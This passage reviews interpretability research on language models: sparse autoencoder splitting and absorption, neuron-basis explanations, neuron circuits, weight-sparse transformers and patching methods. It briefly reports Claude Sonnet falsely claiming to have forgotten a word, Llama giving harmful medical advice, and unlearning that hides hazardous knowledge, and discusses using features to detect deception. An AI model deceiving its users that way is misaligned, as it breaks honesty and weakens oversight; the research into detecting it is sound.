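Feature splitting appeared even in the one-layer model, where a dictionary of 512 entries had a single feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. With 4,096 entries there were three. One responded mainly to letters, another mainly to digits, and the third, which at first puzzled the researchers, to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. In Sonnet, a San Francisco feature split into two and then into eleven as the dictionary grew from 1 million to 34 million entries.

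Bricken and colleagues saw splitting as fairly harmless, since a coarse dictionary could give an overview and a fine one could fill in the details. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption behind this view in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members have no smaller parts). Their main experiments used eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 entries each.

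The test for completeness was to insert single entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. An entry that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller dictionary had missed, while one that made it worse duplicated something already there. Entries whose directions had no close match in the smaller dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction. In the second-smallest dictionary, 657 of the 1,536 entries had no close match in the smallest, including one that responded to "make sure". The smaller dictionaries were therefore incomplete as well as coarse.

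The larger dictionaries were less atomic. For example, a network might represent three colours and three shapes separately. A small dictionary can use six entries, two of which activate for a blue square. A dictionary with nine entries can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. If the directions for "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and have length 1, using both incurs a penalty of 2λ. Their sum has length √2, so a single "blue square" entry incurs a penalty of only about 1.41λ. The loss therefore favours combined entries even if the network has no separate representation of blue squares.

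Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of one GPT-2 dictionary. The entry for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of an entry's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct entry from five options 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The experiment makes it unlikely that all the entries are atomic, but it does not show that GPT-2 builds its representation of Einstein from these particular parts.

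Absorption is a less visible problem. Suppose that "animal" and "dog" have perpendicular directions of length 1. Text about dogs should activate both entries, for a penalty of 2λ. If the dog entry's direction also includes the animal direction, the animal entry can stay inactive on dogs. The reconstruction is identical, and the penalty falls to 1.41λ. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that, for features related in this way, there is a family of dictionaries in which the penalty falls steadily as absorption increases, while the reconstruction stays perfect.

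The animal entry would then look like a detector for animals but miss dogs, and no measure of reconstruction error would reveal the gap. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use a single feature to detect deception or dangerous requests. The incentive to merge features exists at any dictionary size. It also exists with TopK, because merging two entries frees a place among the k that may be active. But a dictionary can only absorb "animal" into "dog" if it has an entry to spare for dogs, so larger dictionaries have more opportunities to absorb and combine features, and enlarging a dictionary can make it less atomic even as it becomes more complete.

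Very fine features are also hard to tell apart. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) describes two features that seemed to represent the colour green, from a dictionary built with a relative of the sparse autoencoder. When researchers suppressed the first, the model changed its answer about the colour of grass from green to red. Suppressing the second left that answer unchanged but changed the answer to a question about green's numerical colour code, because the second feature concerned such codes. The researchers then made ten groups of similar-looking features and had Claude Opus 4.7 guess which one in each group would affect the answer. Its score improved from 0.446 to 0.355 when it was given information about the later features that each one influenced, where 0 is perfect and random guessing would average 0.5. So some differences that look like pointless splitting are real but hard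 to see from the usual descriptions.

### Error that more entries do not remove

Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better, but with diminishing returns. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted the error of a fully trained autoencoder with n entries, of which k are active, as

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k).

An error of 1 means that the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the second does not depend on n. With 32 active entries, the formula gives these values:

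| Dictionary entries | Error that shrinks with size | Constant error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 16 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The last row is a rough projection because it goes far beyond the sizes the team tested. Allowing 128 active entries instead of 32 lowers the constant part only to about 0.18.

The dictionaries that Leask and colleagues trained show similar diminishing returns on a smaller scale. Going from 768 to 98,304 entries cut the squared error from 2.72 to 1.14, but the last doubling cut it only from 1.21 to 1.14. The share of GPT-2's performance recovered, relative to setting the activations to zero, rose from 91.5% to 98.0%.

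Gao and colleagues had not expected a constant error. They suggested that activations might contain random noise or structure that a sparse sum of directions cannot capture. Templeton and colleagues consider it plausible that some features are curved or many-dimensional shapes instead of single directions. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also found a constant term in the error of autoencoders for a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model. A linear function of the original activation could predict a large part of the error. The size of a small dictionary's error on each token also predicted the size of a large dictionary's error there, so the same inputs stayed difficult as dictionaries grew.

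If the constant error is real, it comes from a mismatch between the method and the activations and would remain at any dictionary size. But the formula was fitted to a limited range, so the error could still fall further outside that range, and a different autoencoder design might have a lower limit.

### Different dictionaries with similar scores

If an autoencoder discovers units that were already in the network, two training runs should find much the same ones. Bricken and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers from different random starting points and fitted a dictionary of features to each. For the median feature in one dictionary, the best match in the other had an activation correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. This is encouraging, but many features still had no very close counterpart. Some of the differences may have come from the transformers rather than the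 autoencoders. As later evidence against sparse autoencoders, Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Paulo and Belrose as finding that the results are highly sensitive to the random starting values.

Korznikov and colleagues' own experiments suggest a reason. They trained ordinary autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and compared them with versions that could learn much less. In one version, the decoder's directions stayed fixed at random values. In another, they could move, but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. A third fixed the encoder's vectors and so largely determined in advance what would activate each entry. These baselines came close to the ordinary autoencoders on every standard test:

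| Test | Random baselines | Ordinary autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts with a few entries | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing specific facts | 0.73 | 0.72 |

If a dictionary can stay close to a random starting point and still score this well, many different dictionaries must score nearly as well on these tests, so which one training produces depends partly on chance. This problem can arise even with a small dictionary, though more entries allow more alternatives.

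The baselines were only partly random, which makes the result less damaging to the features. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can turn by about 37 degrees. In a space with thousands of dimensions, that can take it from almost no similarity with a real feature to a similarity of about 0.6. The versions with fixed directions could still learn when to use them. The baselines' scores may therefore partly reflect real learning, but the tests cannot distinguish well between a dictionary that matches the network's features and one that only approximates them.

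### Features of random networks

A stricter test removes what the network itself has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to about 7 billion parameters. They replaced the models' weights with random numbers of a similar scale, then trained TopK autoencoders on both the original and the random networks. A language model wrote a description of each feature from examples, then used it to judge whether the right tokens were marked in other examples.

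In the largest model, features from the trained and random networks got similar scores. When the trained model instead received fresh random noise for every token, the scores fell almost to chance. In the smallest models, features from the trained networks scored higher than those from the random ones, but the gap narrowed as the models grew, so this kind of score was less informative for larger networks.

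A likely explanation is that text is already sparse, since any particular word appears only occasionally. A random network scrambles words but may preserve enough of their differences for an autoencoder to find an entry that responds only to "serendipitous". Such an entry is easy to describe, but it reflects the text more than anything the network has computed. Heap and colleagues found support for this when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. Features became less tied to single tokens in the deeper layers of trained networks, but not in those of random ones.

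Bricken and colleagues had found something similar in 2023 after shuffling the weights of their one-layer model. Many of the resulting features responded to single tokens, and the researchers could make little sense of the rest. Random networks do not undermine another of their arguments. An autoencoder is trained only on activations, with no information about how the rest of the network uses them. So if forcing a feature on changes the output as its description predicts, this is evidence that the network uses the feature. The addition feature in Sonnet passes this test. But researchers usually run it on a few chosen features, and the failures above concern the millions of others.

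### Features as tools

Leask and colleagues doubt that a single best dictionary exists, but still think sparse autoencoders may be useful and advise researchers to try several sizes for each task. Templeton and colleagues emphasise that a dictionary can reveal concepts nobody thought to look for. When Sonnet falsely claimed to have forgotten a word, they noticed that a feature for internal conflict was active. Strengthening it made the model reveal the word and say that it could not forget. Neither defence requires the features to be canonical. How well features do on practical tasks compared with simpler methods is a separate question.

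Anthropic still uses sparse autoencoders to study safety-relevant behaviour. The June issue of its *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them valuable for this purpose, but notes that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or wording. A new variant averages the residual stream over a whole conversation turn before applying the autoencoder. If 100 features are active per token, a 500-token turn gives 50,000 feature activations, while the average gives only 100.

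The researchers tested this on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge. In one example, the model had wrongly named 95 as the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9. The most active ordinary features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the most active averaged feature concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles. The judge preferred the averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But when it had to pick the right turn out of ten, it succeeded 74% of the time using averaged features and 95% using ordinary ones. Averaging makes a dictionary's output much shorter but loses detail, and it doesn't remove the incentives for absorption and combined features.

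## Neurons and weights as the parts

Researchers can study a network's own neurons without training a dictionary first, which avoids the reconstruction error a dictionary introduces. The neurons stay fixed once training ends, so two teams working on the same model have the same units. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that neurons in current language models are easier to describe than many researchers believed when they gave up on neurons as too polysemantic. Other researchers study the weights instead. Some split the weights of a trained network into simple components, and others train new networks in which nearly all the weights are zero.

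### What a neuron reads and writes

Most current language models use a gated type of neuron, in a design called SwiGLU. Each neuron has two vectors for reading, a gate vector g and an "up" vector u, and one vector for writing, w. If x is the residual stream at one token position, rescaled to a standard size, the neuron's activation is

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), where SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)),

and the neuron adds a times w to the residual stream.

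SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones close to zero, so the gate mostly determines whether the neuron is active, while u · x sets the sign and much of the size. If g · x = 3 and u · x = 2, the activation is about 5.7. If u · x = −2 instead, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron subtracts its vector instead of adding it. If g · x = −3 and u · x = 2, the activation is only about −0.28. Researchers call the positive and negative sides of a neuron its poles, and often describe them separately because they can respond to different inputs.

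The inputs that activate a neuron can look much more varied than its output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, that activates on a question about a password-cracking tool and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron adds "John". An older automated description, based only on what activates the neuron, doesn't mention the name.

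### Whether polysemanticity was misread

Nick Cammarata helped find the best-known evidence for superposition, which came from InceptionV1, but now considers that evidence a mistake. Cammarata says so in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay offered as a working hypothesis. Cammarata works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and so has a commercial interest in networks being interpretable.

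The evidence was the car feature that InceptionV1 appeared to spread over several dog neurons. If the network were storing the car there, later neurons should recover it from that particular combination of dog neurons, but Cammarata reports that none do. Cammarata also never saw another such circuit, and the essay reports no other known published example.

InceptionV1's last layer had almost no easily interpretable neurons. Cammarata attributes this to flaws in the architecture, which made the later layers overflow, and to weak tools, which made the neurons look even less coherent. When the model was retrained with newer architectural improvements but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

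Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that all of them were broadly interpretable. The neurons in smaller networks represented broader categories, so a small network might have one neuron for all cars where a larger one had separate neurons for many kinds of car. Superposition predicts instead that a network with too few neurons will use the same neuron for unrelated things.

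This is encouraging evidence about scale, but it comes from image classifiers. Their training labels are human categories, which may push the last layers in particular towards concepts people recognise. Language models are not trained on such labels. Even among image classifiers, the result depends on the architecture. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* finds that neurons in AlexNet, a network from 2012, give less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most.

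For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. In these audits, roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters. By contrast, a 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

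The percentages depend heavily on what counts as one job. Cammarata explains most of the remaining polysemanticity by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new meanings from its original one during training. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron could reasonably call it polysemantic. Weak activations also make the count less clear. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

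The hypothesis is hard to refute because people can find some connection between almost any two topics. Retraining would test it more strictly. If networks pack unrelated concepts together wherever they don't interfere, new training runs should produce different combinations. If neurons grow from one meaning into related ones, the combinations should follow recognisable patterns, and researchers should be able to watch them form. Cammarata says this growth shows up in every case examined so far.

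A neuron can also look incoherent because the researcher doesn't know the concept it represents. A comment on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of someone who knows little about thermodynamics and examines a direction that tracks a system's entropy. They probably couldn't tell what a few example texts have in common.

### How many neurons a model needs

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small groups of neurons, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the selected experts' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

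Loss measures how little probability a model gives to the tokens that come next. For a model with a loss of 2.0, a 2.9% rise would bring the loss to 2.058 and lower the typical probability it gives to the correct token from 13.5% to 12.8%. The strongest neurons are chosen separately for each token, so the result does not mean that 92.2% of the neurons are useless. A neuron that contributes almost nothing to a sentence about cooking may be essential for one about tax law.

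The 92.2% figure also excludes the shared expert, which processes every token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that the Goodfire team kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's selected experts but left the shared expert intact, so the model kept about 18% of its active neurons overall. Ranking all the neurons together lowers that share to 12% for the same rise in loss, so the activity is still sparse, but less so than 92.2% suggests.

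The same forum post, from a little-known group, gives the most direct evidence on what happens as models grow. The group tested 23 open models, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, and found how many neurons each had to keep per token if its loss could rise by no more than 2.9%. In the four families of dense models, which have no router, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them:

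| Family | Sizes compared (parameters) | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

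In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. In every model family, the number of neurons needed grew more slowly than the number of parameters, which is encouraging for decomposition. But a full account of how the largest Gemma 3 model processes a single token would still involve hundreds of thousands of neurons.

Those counts may understate the growth, because a 2.9% rise in loss need not represent the same damage in models of different sizes. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* makes this point about GPT-2 and the much larger GPT-4. Destroying 95% of GPT-4's circuits might change its outputs only modestly, since the remaining 5% could be enough for the most common predictions. Average loss gives little weight to abilities that a model seldom uses, so the test could remove the neurons behind a rare but dangerous behaviour.

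Mixture-of-experts models raise a further difficulty. In two of them, inneratom-ai found that expert neurons respond to few distinct tokens partly because the router sends them similar tokens. Sorting the same tokens with a simple clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective. The group had not run this check on the model Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being processed.

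### Predicting what a neuron does

To describe a neuron, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. They grouped its activations into modes, each with its own computational role, and AI agents then ran experiments and wrote a description. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. One exception was a neuron for Colorado that had a rare mode for tornadoes.

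The descriptions did well on three tests. In the first, a language model given a neuron's description could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This comparison is fairly easy because random text seldom mentions, for example, Colorado. It would be harder to tell a neuron for Colorado from one for the Rocky Mountains.

A judge with high accuracy can also raise many false alarms. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time, both when the neuron fires strongly and when it doesn't. In 1,000 passages, the judge would raise about 50 false alarms, and there would be only one real case. Finding rare events in a large collection of text would therefore require a much more accurate description.

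The second test concerned the strength of the activations. The researchers switched a neuron off, which damaged the model's predictions, and then put back activations that a language model had simulated from the description. The simulated activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage. If switching a neuron off did 10 units of damage, of which 8 were repairable, the simulation would repair about 5.8.

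The 73% applies only to strong activations, where neurons have most of their effect. Tigges and colleagues place these above the 97th percentile of a neuron's activations or below the 3rd. The descriptions are most precise for the strongest activations, so they miss much of a neuron's behavior but relatively little of its effect on the output.

In the third test, agents used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This makes it less likely that the descriptions just summarise examples the agents had already seen.

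The pseudonymous critic testingthewaters (2026) asks in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* which texts these results come from. People want explanations of a model mainly to anticipate what it will do in unfamiliar situations, so the post proposes tests on gibberish, malicious prompts and new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also suggests that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Results on ordinary text do not meet this standard by themselves, because a reader can also guess that a passage about Denver will activate a neuron for Colorado.

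### Three objections to neurons

Shone and Dunlap, fellows in a programme run by Anthropic, tested three common objections to using neurons as units. To interpret a neuron's output, they used the Jacobian lens, which identifies the concepts a model is ready to put into words. The technique comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026).

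One objection to treating neurons as the parts of a network is that they respond to unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, which undermines the view that neurons are arbitrary mixtures. But Gurnee and colleagues hold that a model can never verbalise most of its processing, so the lens may miss part of what a neuron contributes.

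Another objection is that representations change from layer to layer, which would make it hard to relate neurons in different layers. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. This matters especially for large models, because researchers would otherwise need a separate interpretation for each of the many layers.

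The third objection, that facts are spread over many neurons, was partly right. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. But most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could still interpret them. Describing the parts of a network can therefore succeed even when a function can't be traced to a single location.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), the same researchers used neurons as practical tools, selecting them by what activates them and what they write, with no labelled training examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than trained classifiers. They steered models about as well as trained methods. They also helped show that most of the "unlearning" methods the team tested seem to hide hazardous knowledge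 instead of removing it.

### Circuits made of neurons

The research laboratory Transluce had already shown that neurons can form small circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked how many neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs to make a verb agree with its subject. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". The researchers measured the difference between the model's scores for the two words. They then kept a chosen set of neurons working normally, fixed all the others at their average values, and calculated

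faithfulness = (difference with the circuit − difference with no neurons) / (difference with the full model − difference with no neurons),

where "no neurons" means that every neuron is at its average. If the full model's difference were 4, the baseline 0 and the circuit's 3.8, the faithfulness would be 0.95. A second measure checked that the behaviour disappears when only the circuit's neurons are fixed at their averages.

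About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both measures, averaged over four kinds of sentence. A circuit of sparse autoencoder features needed about as many units. The same neuron at two token positions counts as two units. Each of the model's layers has 14,336 neurons, so 200 is a tiny fraction of the total.

Earlier researchers had missed this partly because they used the wrong baseline. They compared autoencoder features with the coordinates of a layer's output, each of which sums contributions from many neurons. Those coordinates have no special role in the calculation, whereas the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. Using the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller. RelP, a better method of estimating each neuron's importance, closed the rest of the gap. For each input, it treats the network's nonlinear steps as fixed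 multipliers, so one backward pass scores every neuron.

The connections between the neurons are less compact. Even for a task as simple as choosing between two forms of a verb, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness, starting from the 1,000 most important neurons. A person could read a list of 200 neurons in an afternoon, but not a diagram of 100,000 connections.

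The team also studied how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Its method automatically selected 257 neurons, from which the researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. When the researchers suppressed the Texas group, the model named another state's capital. In most of 50 similar questions, changing the strength of one neuron in the capital group made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

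These interventions are good evidence that the model first identifies the state and then its capital. They provide little evidence about the other 234 neurons, and changing the group for "state" did not alter the model's top answer. Arora and colleagues accept that a reasonably comprehensive circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Their next system, *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), addresses this problem by automatically grouping neurons that were activated by similar input tokens and promoted similar outputs. It recovered the steps of the Dallas example. It also found groups of neurons responsible for the harmful medical advice that Llama gave in response to one prompt, and the researchers could use these groups to steer the model.

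ADAG also revealed a limit of the usual method of interpreting neurons by looking at the words around the token where they fire. The eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. Deeper neurons depend increasingly on text further back, so a description based on a short excerpt can easily miss what caused the activation.

Neuron circuits leave attention largely unexplained. RelP keeps each attention pattern fixed at its value for the input, so a circuit can show what information a head carried from "Dallas" to a later word, but not why the head attended to "Dallas".

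### Splitting the weights into components

Weights, like neurons, are already present in a network, and parameter decomposition divides them into parts, on the theory that a mechanism is a piece of the network's parameters that can act independently. Its first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, and its successor, stochastic parameter decomposition, both appeared in 2025. Each represents the weights as a sum of simple components, only a few of which should matter for any one input.

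In the stochastic version, every component of a weight matrix W is the product of a writing vector and a reading vector, so that

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

A small additional network estimates how important each component is for the current input, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training then scales the unimportant components down by random amounts and checks whether the output changes. In outline, it minimises

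loss = (mismatch between W and the sum) + α(change in output when unimportant components are scaled down) + β(total importance of all components).

The first term ensures that the components add up to the real weights, the second ensures that components rated unimportant really can be removed, and the third ensures that few components count as important. The constants α and β balance the three terms.

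In a weight matrix with the rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), none of the four weights has an obvious role of its own. But the matrix is the sum of two components, one with the rows (2, 2) and (2, 2), the other with the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The second component outputs zero for the input (1, 1), and the first outputs zero for the input (1, −1). If the network receives only these two inputs, each component handles one of them.

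If the inputs were (1, 0) and (0, 1) instead, both components would be active every time. Splitting the matrix into its two columns would then be better, since each input uses only one column. The best components therefore depend on the data as well as the weights, so a decomposition based on ordinary text might fit unusual inputs poorly.

The method avoids one weakness of sparse autoencoders because its parts have to reproduce the network's calculation, not just its activations. But it has mainly succeeded on toy models whose mechanisms researchers already knew. By late 2025, researchers had applied the stochastic version to GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, and found components related to golf and basketball. They were still far from fully decomposing even this small model.

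### Training with mostly zero weights

Researchers can train a network to be less tangled from the start instead of untangling a finished one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with small transformers trained on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections, which made it difficult to spread a concept over many neurons.

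The team wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still perform it with everything else held at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with the same overall loss. Removing them severely harmed performance on the tasks, so the models had no good substitute elsewhere.

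The circuit for quotation marks has just 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark is present, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head later uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

Another circuit determines whether a list of numbers should end with one bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1 and the threshold is 0.15. After 10 tokens, a simple list averages 0.1 and a nested list, which has two opening brackets, averages 0.2, so the circuit tells them apart. After 40 tokens, the nested list's average has fallen to 0.05, so the circuit treats it as a simple list.

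The researchers predicted this mistake from the circuit and confirmed it in the complete model. An explanation that correctly predicts a surprising failure is much more convincing than one that only fits familiar examples. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, so the explanation also gave some information about networks that had not been made sparse.

These are the clearest circuits in the study. The researchers interpreted only three by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. The account of bracket counting leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread across several nodes that also had other functions.

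Gao and colleagues found that making a model sparser while keeping its total size fixed made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both. So size can help interpretability, at least within the range they tested, but they found it difficult to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

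A more serious obstacle is that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense one of comparable ability. Better software could reduce this, but the researchers think sparse networks of this kind are unlikely ever to match the efficiency of dense ones. They do not expect to train or fully interpret a leading model this way. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* calls the work "a very ambitious bet".

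Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained a four-layer sparse model alongside "bridges", which translate its activations into those of an existing dense model and back. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other type. They suggest building sparse models like this for narrow but important behaviours, such as deception. This would be a much smaller task than covering everything a model can do, but it would first require a set of inputs that reliably brings out the behaviour.

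### What legible neurons would leave open

If Cammarata is right that nearly every neuron in a large model has one main job, researchers could search for neurons related to a dangerous topic, or watch which ones become active as a model works. They would not need to train a dictionary or worry about one feature absorbing another. They could also test whether a network is nearly decomposable without having to choose the units.

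Leaving even a few percent of neurons unexplained would matter in a large model. If researchers could not explain 3% of the neurons needed for one token in the largest Gemma 3 model, about 8,600 unexplained neurons could still contribute to a behaviour that someone wanted to rule out.

Weak activations raise the same problem, since many small effects can add up. The 2.9% rise in loss means that their combined effect is small on average, but it could still be large on some inputs.

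A reader with a perfect description of the Colorado neuron would know only that the model has registered Colorado, not whether it will use the information to answer a question or to deceive the person who asked. That depends on how the neuron interacts with others, and the 286,000 neurons in the Gemma 3 example form about 41 billion pairs. The two neurons in most pairs probably have little direct influence on each other for any one token, but the exceptions can change from one token to the next.

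## Tracing how the parts work together

Circuit discovery is the search for the units and connections that produce a particular behaviour. A large network has too many connections to test one by one, but researchers can now estimate the effect of all of them with a few runs of the model. Parts that can substitute for one another and behaviour that unfolds over many tokens are harder problems.

### Testing one connection at a time

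The most direct test is activation patching. Researchers choose a score M, such as how strongly the model prefers "Paris" to "Rome". They then copy one component's activation from a run on a second prompt into a run on the first, and calculate

effect = M(run with the replacement) − M(normal run).

A large effect shows that the answer depends on the component, but not which later components use its output. Path patching can identify them, because it changes only what one component sends to one other. Suppose a model reads "A B C A B" and should predict "C". An early attention head copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of "C" holds a record of the "B" before it. An induction head at the second "B" attends to the position with that record and copies "C". Path patching can test whether the early head matters because of what it sends to the induction head.

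*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automates the search for circuits. It starts at the output and works backwards, replacing the activation on one connection at a time. If the score changes by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the connection. Otherwise it keeps the connection and tests the ones that feed into it. The connections left at the end are the circuit. In a small language model, ACDC recovered most of a circuit that researchers had already found by hand.

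Suppose a model has 10,000 components, and each can send information to any later one. That gives 10,000 × 9,999 / 2, or about 50 million, possible connections, and doubling the number of components roughly quadruples that number. ACDC skips the inputs of any component it has already cut off, but in the worst case it has to run the model once for every connection.

### Estimating every effect at once

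Attribution patching avoids these separate runs by using the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes when an activation changes slightly. If a component's activation is a on the first prompt and a′ on the second, then

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a.

A single backward pass, which training also uses, gives the gradient for every activation in the network. The method therefore needs two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass, however many components there are. Edge attribution patching does the same for connections by multiplying the change in one component's output by the gradient at the input of the component that receives it.

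If a forward pass takes a tenth of a second and a backward pass twice as long, the two approaches compare as follows for the 50 million connections:

| Method | Passes per pair of prompts | Time for one pair | Time for 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching each connection | 50 million | 58 days | 16 years |
| Attribution patching | 3 | 0.4 seconds | 40 seconds |

When the components are neurons, even testing them one at a time is impractical. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations when Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, processes a 1,024-token prompt. They recommend using attribution patching as a filter, then checking the highest-ranked components with real patching.

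Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, argue that mechanistic interpretability would be practically doomed if different networks did not learn similar circuits, because identifying circuits would become combinatorially unsolvable. They are too pessimistic about the search for circuits, which is now fast enough to repeat for each new model. Interpreting the circuits it finds takes much longer, and similar circuits would save a lot of that work.

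### When the estimates are wrong

Attribution patching assumes that the score changes linearly with an activation, but attention often violates this assumption. If only one position's attention score s varies, the weight on that position follows the curve 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Lowering s from 6 to −2 cuts the weight from 0.998 to 0.119, a fall of 0.88. But the curve is almost flat at 6, so the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.02, and the component looks about 45 times less important than it is. Kramár and colleagues fix this by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the later steps, which takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

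Kramár and colleagues also found components whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel out. Suppose a component raises the score by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a true effect of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is only 0.1. To reduce such errors, they repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the sizes of the estimates.

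Two years later, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to nonlinear steps in the rest of the network, after the component itself. They correct for it by adding a second term:

estimated effect = slope × change + ½ × curvature × change².

For a component with a slope of 2, a change of 3 and a curvature of −1, the original estimate is 6 and the corrected one is 1.5. The correction is 75% as large as the original estimate, a sign that the estimate is unreliable. Real activations are vectors, so the curvature is a matrix, but researchers can calculate the second term without writing out the matrix. They can save time by correcting only the components with a high warning score.

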